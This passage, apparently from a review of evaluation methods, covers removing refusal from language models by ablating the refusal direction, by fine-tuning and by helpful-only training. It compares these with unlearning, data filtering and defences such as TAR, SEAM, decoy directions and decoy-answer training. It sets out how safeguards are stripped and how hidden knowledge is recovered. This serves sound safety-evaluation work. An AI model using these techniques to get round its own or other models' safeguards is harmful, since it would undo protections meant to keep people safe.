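Most ablation studies have no score from before the model learned to refuse. Nikolić and colleagues' design would provide one. Researchers would measure a model's accuracy, teach it to refuse, and ablate the refusal direction. They could then compare its answers with its original ones.

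Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of biology questions correctly. The researchers train it to refuse biology, then ablate it. It now attempts 95% of the questions and gets 72% of those attempts right. If the 5% it still refuses are no easier or harder than the rest, the cost of ablation is

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.72}{0.80} = 10\%$$

of its original accuracy. The researchers could also see which questions it used to get right and now gets wrong. An evaluator looking only at the ablated model would have put the missing knowledge at 28%, when the true figure was 20%.

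Nobody seems to have published this test for ablation, which was not among Nikolić and colleagues' eight methods. In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) measured the jailbreak tax of a different technique, which combines the refusing model's predictions with those of two smaller models. The tax on mathematics was close to zero, but the smaller models may have contributed to the right answers. Frank came closer to the test by ablating models that avoided politically sensitive history. The facts were easy to check, but Frank had no record of what the models could answer before they learned to avoid the subject.

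Researchers would need to choose the prompts carefully. If they train a model to refuse biology questions and then subtract its average activation on other questions from its average on biology questions, the resulting direction will partly represent biology itself. Removing it might damage the model's knowledge of biology for reasons largely unrelated to refusal.

Nikolić and colleagues' arithmetic problems about bombs avoid this difficulty because they trigger the refusals a model already has. Researchers could compute the direction from ordinary harmful requests that contain no arithmetic, and use the matching problems about unicorns as the baseline. The published results for these problems cover only Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public, but the same method would work on an open-weight model. The method would test reasoning better than knowledge of pathogens.

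### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removes refusal very effectively. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and scored the results with Souly and colleagues' judge. The three strongest attacks all fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, and their average scores were between 0.81 and 0.84 out of 1. Directional ablation was not one of the nine attacks, so the study doesn't show whether it would have removed more refusal than fine-tuning.

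An evaluator who picks the version of a model that looks most harmful can end up with a bad control. Hossain and colleagues rejected any version that lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder form of MMLU. Without that limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. It would answer almost anything but had lost most of its ability to answer correctly. Even this limit is loose for a test of knowledge, since it would accept a fall from 59% to about 53%.

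Unlike ablation, fine-tuning can also teach the model some of the answers. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to tell restored knowledge from new knowledge. Eight unlearning methods, each applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, lowered its score on WMDP's biology questions from 70% to between 24% and 32%. The best prompt-based attack on each version raised the score only to between 27% and 39%. The best tampering attack raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. The eighth reached only 36%, but that model had difficulty producing fluent text.

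The strongest tampering attacks were short fine-tuning runs, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Some of them used biology papers from the collections published with WMDP, including the papers meant for unlearning, so in principle the model could have learned the answers from those papers instead of recovering what it knew.

The scores recovered so quickly that new learning is unlikely to be the main explanation. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points, and so few papers are unlikely to contain the answers to that many of the 1,273 questions. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training. The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different models, but relearning something seems to take far less training than learning it for the first time. New learning could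 still account for a small part of the gain.

*Password-locked* models offer a cleaner test, because researchers know in advance that the ability is there. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the abilities without the password. This worked even when the demonstrations came from a narrow subject, so they can't have taught the model all the abilities that returned. Rewarding good answers, without demonstrations, also worked in many cases but was less reliable.

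In other cases, fine-tuning clearly adds ability. On 20 harmless chemistry tasks in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 before ablation and 0.81 after it, while a fine-tuned version scored 1.41. The original model had no reason to refuse these tasks, so greater willingness to answer can't explain the fine-tuned version's higher score.

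An evaluator can reduce the risk that fine-tuning teaches the model the tested material by training only on examples from unrelated subjects, though Arditi and colleagues note that a good set of harmful requests and compliant answers takes considerable effort to make. Fine-tuning is more suitable when the question is what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can teach the model new material as well as remove its refusals.

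### Helpful-only models

A developer can also make a *helpful-only* model, a version trained to assist with every request. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made one in 2025 while assessing gpt-oss. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused nearly 0% of them, and it kept its ability on tests such as GPQA.

The researchers kept the training that made gpt-oss helpful-only separate from the training on biology and hacking problems, which was meant to make the model as dangerous as possible. Only the helpful-only version comes close to a control that changes only the model's willingness to answer, because the other versions might get a right answer from the practice problems or the web.

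The hacking tests need no control for refusal because the original gpt-oss never refused them, so its failures there can't have been refusals. On the hardest tests, which simulate a whole computer network, every version scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools.

The researchers also used helpful-only training to test whether reducing biology data had an effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini. The two models scored about equally on general tests, and they also scored about equally on biology after the researchers removed refusals from both in the same way. Unequal refusal therefore can't have hidden a gap, and the reduction in biology text seems to have made little difference.

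According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the versions with extra training did not reach its "High" threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk. This contributed to the decision to release the model.

A helpful-only model may be an imperfect control. OpenAI trained the refusals out of a model that already had them, and that training could have changed other behaviour too. Rewarding compliance doesn't teach the model facts, but it might encourage confident answers where the model would otherwise have answered "I don't know". A version that never had safety training would avoid the side effects of removing refusals, though it might differ from the released model in other ways.

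The larger obstacle is access, since OpenAI did not release the weights of its altered models and outside evaluators usually have to rely on what developers choose to share. Nikolić and colleagues urge developers to give researchers access to versions without safety training. Developers could also test ablation by ablating the released model and checking whether it gets the same questions right as the version without safety training.

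### The methods side by side

| Method | Does it remove refusal? | Does it harm ability? | Can it teach the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Often almost completely, but some newer models keep much of it | Usually little on factual tests, often 5–30% on hard reasoning tests | No |
| Multiple choice | Almost completely, if the model must reply with a letter | No, but it tests recognition only | The options give hints and allow guessing |
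| Jailbreak prompts | Varies widely | From almost nothing to 92% | Only if the prompt contains examples or hints |
| Prefilling | Often, but refusal can return later in the reply | Possibly, if the model skips its reasoning | Only if the opening contains part of the answer |
| Fine-tuning | Very effectively | From little to severe | Yes, if the examples cover the subject |
| Helpful-only training | Almost completely in gpt-oss | Little in gpt-oss | Unlikely, if it rewards only compliance |

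## What ablated models show about different safeguards

Ablation removes refusal, so its effect on a model depends on how the developer's safeguard works. The table gives the result expected from the control for each kind of safeguard, assuming the edit itself does not damage the model.

| Safeguard | Does the ablated model attempt hazardous questions? | Are its answers right? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | As often as if it had never learned to refuse |
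| Unlearning that hides knowledge | Yes, though it may write nonsense | Seldom, until a different edit undoes the unlearning |
| Unlearning that erases knowledge | Yes | Seldom |
| Data filtering | Yes | Seldom, unless the prompt supplies the answer |
| Training that protects refusal | No | Unknown |
| Training that plants false answers | Yes | Seldom, although the model has the knowledge |

In four of the six rows, the predicted result is a model that answers but gets the answers wrong, even though in two of those four it still has the knowledge. Ablating refusal doesn't show whether the knowledge is missing or still there, so evaluators need further tests.

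### Refusal training

The ablation control works best on models whose only safeguard is refusal training. Carleo and colleagues' largest code model went from no successes to about nine in ten after ablation. Dombrowski and colleagues' models stopped refusing but kept their scores on hazardous knowledge.

Public discussion of ablated models tends to focus on compliance. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting the internet, graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorist activity. Two of the models were public versions whose safeguards other people had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of replies were full refusals, and another 15% warned of the danger but still gave the content.

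These figures measure what the organisation calls disposition, or willingness. The organisation also looked at correctness for requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one reply that went beyond what a web search would find, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions at least once. These counts don't show how often any model was right. The rates of 89% and 100% are therefore good evidence that the two models had lost their safeguards, but not of how much correct help a user would get from them.

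### Safety built into the first training

Some developers build safety into a model's pretraining instead of only adding refusals afterwards. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether this makes refusal harder to remove. They used six versions of a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, trained on different data. One version was trained on an unaltered mixture of text, and another on text that had passed a safety filter. The rest added unsafe material rewritten as educational material, and some also had tags marking harmful content, dialogues in which the model refuses, or both. The researchers also included four ordinary models, made an ablated copy of each of the ten, and gave all 20 systems 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts each.

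The version that combined all these measures refused almost as many harmful prompts after ablation as before. The version with only filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other version before ablation, but stopped refusing many of them afterward. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that a mixture of measures spreads the signals of danger across many features of the activations, so that removing one direction leaves enough signals to trigger a refusal. They also call refusal-only training the most fragile kind, but none of the six versions had refusal dialogues as its only safeguard. Adding such dialogues to the filtered and rewritten text made refusal harder to remove.

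The choice of edit may explain some of the remaining refusals. The researchers subtracted each set's average from its activations, then removed the direction along which the resulting activations varied most. The subtraction discards the difference between the harmful and harmless averages that ordinary ablation uses. The edit still reduced refusals in several models, but it had no effect on their Qwen3 model. In Winninger's experiments, removing the ordinary refusal direction did work on a small Qwen3 model.

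Agnihotri and colleagues counted refusals but did not grade the answers for correctness, so their results can't show whether the safety filter kept any dangerous knowledge out of the model.

### Unlearning

If unlearning erased knowledge, an edit that only removes something from the activations should not bring that knowledge back. Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). For one leading unlearning method, the edit restored nearly all the knowledge.

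That method is RMU, which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP. RMU trains some of the model's early layers so that hazardous text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. It does this by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - \lambda u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{original}}\rVert^2$$

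Here $h_{\text{new}}$ is an activation in the model during unlearning, and $h_{\text{original}}$ is the corresponding activation before unlearning. The vector $u$ is the random direction, $\lambda$ sets how far the activations should move along $u$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to ordinary text.

Łucki and colleagues did not remove a refusal direction. They ran the same hazardous questions through the unlearned model and the original model, and at each layer $\ell$ they subtracted one average activation from the other:

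$$r^{(\ell)} = \mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{original}}$$

Arditi and colleagues compared two sets of requests in one model to find how the requests it refuses differ from those it answers. Comparing two models on the same questions instead shows what unlearning changed, since the subject of the questions largely cancels out.

A correct answer after this edit therefore shows that unlearning had hidden the knowledge, whereas after ordinary ablation it shows that the model had been unwilling to answer. Unwillingness may play no part here, since an RMU model tends to produce gibberish on hazardous subjects instead of refusing. The edit uses the original model, which has the knowledge, but only to compute one average vector per layer. Those few vectors can't hold the answers to more than 3,000 questions, so the unlearned model must have kept what it needed to answer them.

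For example, suppose two questions produce the activations (1, 2, 0) and (2, −1, 0), and unlearning adds 50 to the third number of each. Each later layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it. If that length is one, the activations become about (0.02, 0.04, 1) and (0.04, −0.02, 1), which are so nearly identical that the model can hardly distinguish the questions. Removing the third direction restores the original activations.

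Ordinary ablation would probably not help in such a case, because a random direction has almost nothing in common with the refusal direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, prove this for any fixed concept direction $s$. If $u$ is a random direction in $d$ dimensions and both vectors have length one, then, for all but very small values of $\epsilon$,

$$P\left(|u^{\top}s| \le \epsilon\right) \ge 1 - 2e^{-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

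With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and $u$ has about a 99% chance of being between −0.05 and 0.05. Removing a refusal direction whose similarity to $u$ is 0.05 leaves 99.75% of what unlearning added along $u$. The proof assumes that all directions are equally likely, but RMU draws only positive numbers for its vector, so the guarantee is not exact. Even so, an evaluator who ablates refusal from an unlearned model and gets a low score can't conclude that the knowledge is gone.

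Developers can also choose a target that isn't random. Dang and colleagues pushed models' representations of hazardous text towards directions for concepts such as truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, and the unlearned models then displayed more of the chosen concept. With truthfulness as the target, Mistral-7B's WMDP score fell from 55.7% to 25.0% (chance level), while its accuracy at picking the true answer on TruthfulQA rose from 28.2% to 34.1%. If the target is refusal, ordinary ablation might undo part of the unlearning, so evaluators need to know the developer's unlearning method to interpret the result.

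### How much came back

Łucki and colleagues also tested negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to assign lower probability to correct answers on the hazardous subject. For comparison, they trained another copy of Zephyr to refuse questions on that subject. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after they removed the direction at every layer. Unprotected Zephyr scored 64.4% in biology, 42.6% in cybersecurity and 58.1% on MMLU.

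| Method and subject | WMDP, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 29.9 → 64.7 | 57.1 → 57.3 |
| NPO, biology | 29.5 → 45.1 | 52.1 → 45.6 |
| Refusal training, biology | 27.9 → 50.7 | 49.7 → 46.7 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 27.7 → 41.6 | 57.1 → 57.3 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 32.7 → 23.4 | 55.2 → 25.6 |
| Refusal training, cybersecurity | 33.5 → 36.9 | 55.0 → 53.2 |

The share of the lost accuracy that an edit recovers is

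$$R = \frac{S_{\text{ablated}} - S_{\text{protected}}}{S_{\text{unprotected}} - S_{\text{protected}}}$$

In cybersecurity, unlearning with RMU lowered the model's score from 42.6% to 27.7%. The score then rose to 41.6%, regaining 93% of the loss. In biology, the RMU model regained all of its loss, compared with 45% for the NPO model and 62% for the refusal-trained model. The researchers also raised the unlearned RMU model's biology score to 54.6% without using the original model.

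Researchers had tried and failed to read the answers directly from the RMU model's intermediate activations, with at most 31.8% accuracy at any layer. Researchers may therefore fail to find knowledge in a model's activations even when a simple edit would restore it.

The refusal-trained copy comes close to the direct test that ablation still lacks, because Łucki and colleagues knew what the model could answer before it learned to refuse. After ablation, its biology score was 50.7%, about a fifth below the original 64.4%. The refusal training may have caused some of that loss, since it treated correct options as replies to avoid and had already lowered the MMLU score by more than 8 points. The researchers also found the direction by comparing two models, which an evaluator of a released model usually can't do.

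All these scores come from multiple-choice questions that count the most probable letter as the model's answer, so they show only that the model can again recognise the right option. Some other attacks on RMU restored the model's ability to pick the right letter but not its ability to converse fluently.

### A low score that came from damage

The NPO model's cybersecurity result is the clearest case of a low score that reflected damage instead of missing knowledge. Ablation lowered the score from 32.7% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The model's MMLU score also fell to about chance, from 55.2% to 25.6%. MMLU covers 57 subjects, most of them unrelated to hacking, so the edit had destroyed the model's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Without the MMLU result, the low cybersecurity score could be mistaken for evidence that unlearning had worked.

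When the researchers ablated a direction at only one layer, MMLU stayed at 55.4% and the cybersecurity score rose 2.3 points to 35.0%, so this milder edit recovered only 23% of the loss. But most of the missing knowledge must still have been in the model after NPO. Fine-tuning on five examples from the unlearning material brought the cybersecurity score to 40.0%, and five examples can't teach the answers to nearly 2,000 questions.

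The damage also depended on the format of the questions. When the researchers added the markers that normally separate the user's and the model's turns in a chat, the model ablated at every layer scored 55.0% on MMLU and 34.1% in cybersecurity. An evaluator should therefore run the general test in the same format as the hazardous one, or the damage may go unnoticed.

Fine-tuning on unrelated material gave further evidence that the knowledge had survived. Ten examples of ordinary biology raised the biology score to 61.6% for RMU, 52.7% for NPO and 57.0% for the refusal-trained copy. A thousand such examples restored all three completely. The NPO model recovered more slowly, which may mean that NPO hides knowledge more thoroughly, but NPO also harmed general ability more than RMU did.

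*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible explanation. It compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. In this account, the model learns to associate terms from the hazardous material with disrupted activations, which hides the knowledge without erasing it. A single such term in a harmless question can then disrupt the answer.

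Unlearning makes it harder to estimate damage from ablation with matched harmless questions. An ordinary model's accuracy on these questions should stay the same or fall after ablation. An unlearned model, however, may fail to answer a harmless biology question that mentions a pathogen before ablation, then answer it correctly afterward. Such improvements can hide damage elsewhere, so evaluators should also include harmless questions that don't contain the unlearned terms.

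### Data filtering

Models that never learned the hazardous material show how a model behaves when it lacks that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on all the data and the others on filtered versions. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main training stage and 9% from the final stage.

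The researchers did not train any of these models to follow instructions or refuse requests, so there are no refusals to ablate, and a filtered model's wrong answer can't be a hidden refusal. The filtered and unfiltered models differ mainly in knowledge, which makes the experiment a useful counterpart to ablation. When the models had to answer biology questions without seeing the options, the filtered ones scored about as well as chance. They showed no apparent loss on unrelated subjects.

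If a developer turned a filtered model into a chatbot and trained it to refuse, and ablation then removed the refusals, the model should attempt nearly every question and get most of them wrong. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can keep out scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency, such as attempting harmful requests or writing toxic text, needs no precise knowledge and can develop from other material. Consistent with this, earlier models trained on text without toxic or otherwise harmful content were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones.

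If this chatbot attempted 95% of a set of four-option questions and guessed blindly each time, it would score only about 24%. The safeguard would be working as intended, because the chatbot would have no dangerous knowledge to give. An evaluator who looked only at the 95% compliance rate would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had failed.

Further training on harmless text can help distinguish a model trained on filtered data from an unlearned one. Training on ten ordinary biology examples restored much of what the unlearned Zephyr models had lost. The filtered models' scores did not improve even after thousands of training steps on Wikipedia articles. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when it detects the hazardous subject.

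A higher multiple-choice score after an edit to the activations does not always mean that the model has recovered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that an attack on the activations raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not on questions without options. They suspect that the gain came from general tricks for choosing between options. Such tricks are a less likely explanation for the RMU model, whose biology score returned almost exactly to its original level, but questions without options would have settled the matter.

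Filtered models can still use a passage in the prompt that states the answer, because they don't need to have stored the fact in their weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that another language model wrote from the summaries of biology papers. With circuit breaking added, the filtered models mostly failed even when they could see the summary, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with the summary. A test of what an ablated model knows should therefore include no supporting text. A separate test with a search tool would show what a user could get from the model.

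### Safeguards against fine-tuning

Developers can also try to protect a model from attackers who fine-tune it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two such safeguards, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to keep refusing after them. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. If the harmful knowledge remains in the model under both safeguards, removing refusal should make it available without any fine-tuning.

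The table shows how often each version of Llama-3.1-8B gave a reply that a judge called harmful, as a percentage of the harmful requests in each of three public sets.

| Requests | Safeguard | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None added | 5 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 96 |
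| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 62 |
| HarmBench | None added | 7 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 33 |

Kuo and colleagues summarise the change, including results for smaller models, as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, but the TAR model already gave harmful replies to 29% of the HarmBench requests before ablation.

The figures after ablation are for an attacker who can make many attempts. The researchers tried 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any version gave a harmful reply. They also chose a single version of each model in advance, using separate requests. For SEAM, that version gave harmful replies to 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but only 8% of HarmBench requests. For TAR, the figures were 6%, 30% and 40%, respectively. An evaluator who uses one ablated model as a control should expect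 results closer to these single-version figures.

TAR's resistance is also hard to interpret. The paper gives two HarmBench figures for TAR after the full search, 33% in the main comparison and 77% in a breakdown by number of attempts. The TAR model also scored only 47.4% on MMLU before ablation, compared with 68.0% for the model without an added safeguard, so it may have produced fewer harmful replies partly because it was less able to write them. Ablation itself changed MMLU scores by no more than 1.5 points in any of the three models.

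These results show that a safeguard against one kind of tampering may offer little protection against another. The judge assessed only whether a reply was harmful, so the results don't measure how much correct help an attacker would get.

### Training that keeps refusal in place

Researchers have since designed safeguards against ablation itself. If they succeed, the ablated model goes on refusing and the control fails.

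*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal across many tokens. After ablation, these models still refused more than 90% of the time, while ordinary models' refusal rates fell by 70 to 80 percentage points, to as low as 13.6%. The fine-tuning itself lowered MMLU by only 0.5% to 1.3%, but after ablation the fine-tuned models lost more general ability than ordinary models did, and none remained fully coherent. The paper suggests that refusal had become more entangled with the models' other functions. An evaluator who forced such a model to answer might therefore get a low score because the edit had damaged the model.

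A model can also learn during training to recover from ablation. According to Young, one method repeatedly removes the refusal direction at random during training so that the model learns to rebuild refusal by other means. This cut attack success by about 95%. Another method, which trains against the removal of refusal, reduced attack success on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%.

Kuo and colleagues got weaker results with their own similar method. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but left that of fine-tuning unchanged. On a smaller Gemma model, it reduced the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%.

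Several newer defences try to make the refusal direction harder to find. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaced the activations that cause refusal with random substitutes and adjusted later layers to respond to the substitutes. After ablation, Llama-3-8B's refusal score was only 2.16 points higher than without the defence. Gemma-2-9B's was 14.70 points higher, but the defence reduced its general usefulness more than Llama's. Gemma's rate of harmful output also stayed about the same, so the extra refusals had not made it noticeably safer.

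*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that misleads attackers looking for the refusal direction. When the model reads a harmful prompt, a few altered components add a strong signal at right angles to that direction. The difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts then points mostly towards this decoy, so ablation removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place. Young reports that the defence cut one attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that the success rate rose again to 65% when attackers re-estimated the direction with the defence in mind. The newest proposal, *INSEP* (2026), aims to make the refusal direction impossible to isolate.

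If a defended model still refuses after ablation, evaluators can try another edit or fall back on multiple-choice questions.

### Decoy answers

Russinovich, at Microsoft Azure, assumes that attackers will remove refusal and tries to make the answers they get unreliable. The defence trains a model to behave normally as released but, after ablation, to answer hazardous questions with fluent, false text that looks real and contains no warnings. The training examples typically change only one critical detail of a correct answer.

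During training, the model learns to give false answers while ablation is simulated and, the rest of the time, to keep refusing hazardous requests and answering harmless ones as before. A test with a harmless marker phrase showed how well training can separate the two states. A model that learned the phrase under simulated ablation produced it in 0.55% of replies before a real ablation and 99.98% after. For a model that learned it through ordinary training, the rate fell from 78.31% to 0.14%.

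Russinovich then applied the defence to eight models and ablated each one afresh. A judge model checked several critical details in each answer and looked for a fatal flaw, an error that would make the procedure fail as written. The table gives the percentage of answers with such a flaw.

| Model | Ablated, without the defence | Ablated, with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6 | 89.9 |
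| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 85.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9 | 65.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6 | 20.2 |

The defence failed Russinovich's own criteria in the smallest Qwen3.5 model. In the other seven models, 51% to 90% of answers had a fatal flaw. Ordinary ablated models also make mistakes, as the middle column shows. In gpt-oss-20b, nearly half the answers were fatally flawed without the defence, so the defence accounts for only 27 percentage points of the 72.6%.

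An evaluation that counts compliance can't detect this defence, because decoy answers are detailed, confident and on topic. Russinovich showed this by training the defended Qwen3-14B further with a reward for compliance. In the most intensive version, the model earned a higher reward than an undefended model given the same training, yet more than half of its answers were fatally flawed. A researcher or attacker who measured only compliance would think the training had succeeded.

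Marking the answers solves that problem, but an evaluator may then take the wrong answers as evidence of ignorance. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60 of 100 hazardous questions, and the defence turns 80% of those correct answers into decoys. After ablation, the model gets 12 right. An evaluator who equates wrong answers with missing knowledge would conclude that the model doesn't know 88% of the answers, when it doesn't know 40%. Testing it on matched harmless questions would not reveal the error if the decoys appear only on hazardous subjects.

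The defence is meant to leave the model's knowledge intact, and Russinovich uses WMDP to check that it does. A high WMDP score combined with poor written answers should therefore make an evaluator suspect decoys. This isn't proof, since an undefended model may also recognise an answer it can't produce.

Repeated sampling gives more direct evidence. By combining 64 answers to each question, Russinovich reconstructed a fully correct procedure for 62.5% of the tested prompts on Qwen3.5-27B, but only 8.3% on Qwen3-14B. Allowing the attacker to check every detail raised the Qwen3-14B figure to 41.7%. Even then, 20 of 100 critical details did not appear correctly in any of the 64 answers. An evaluator can therefore ask a defended model the same question dozens of times, get decoy answers, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the correct one.

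A flawed answer can also be dangerous. Russinovich counts a procedure as a failure if it would not work as written, but it may still be unsafe to attempt. Writing decoys that are reliably harmless remains an open problem.

Evaluators are more likely to detect decoys if they also test the model without ablating it. The defence leaves the released model's behaviour almost unchanged, so it offers no protection against a jailbreak prompt. If a prompt gets correct answers from the released model and the ablated version gets the same questions wrong, the model has the knowledge, and the ablated version's errors must come from decoys or damage caused by ablation.
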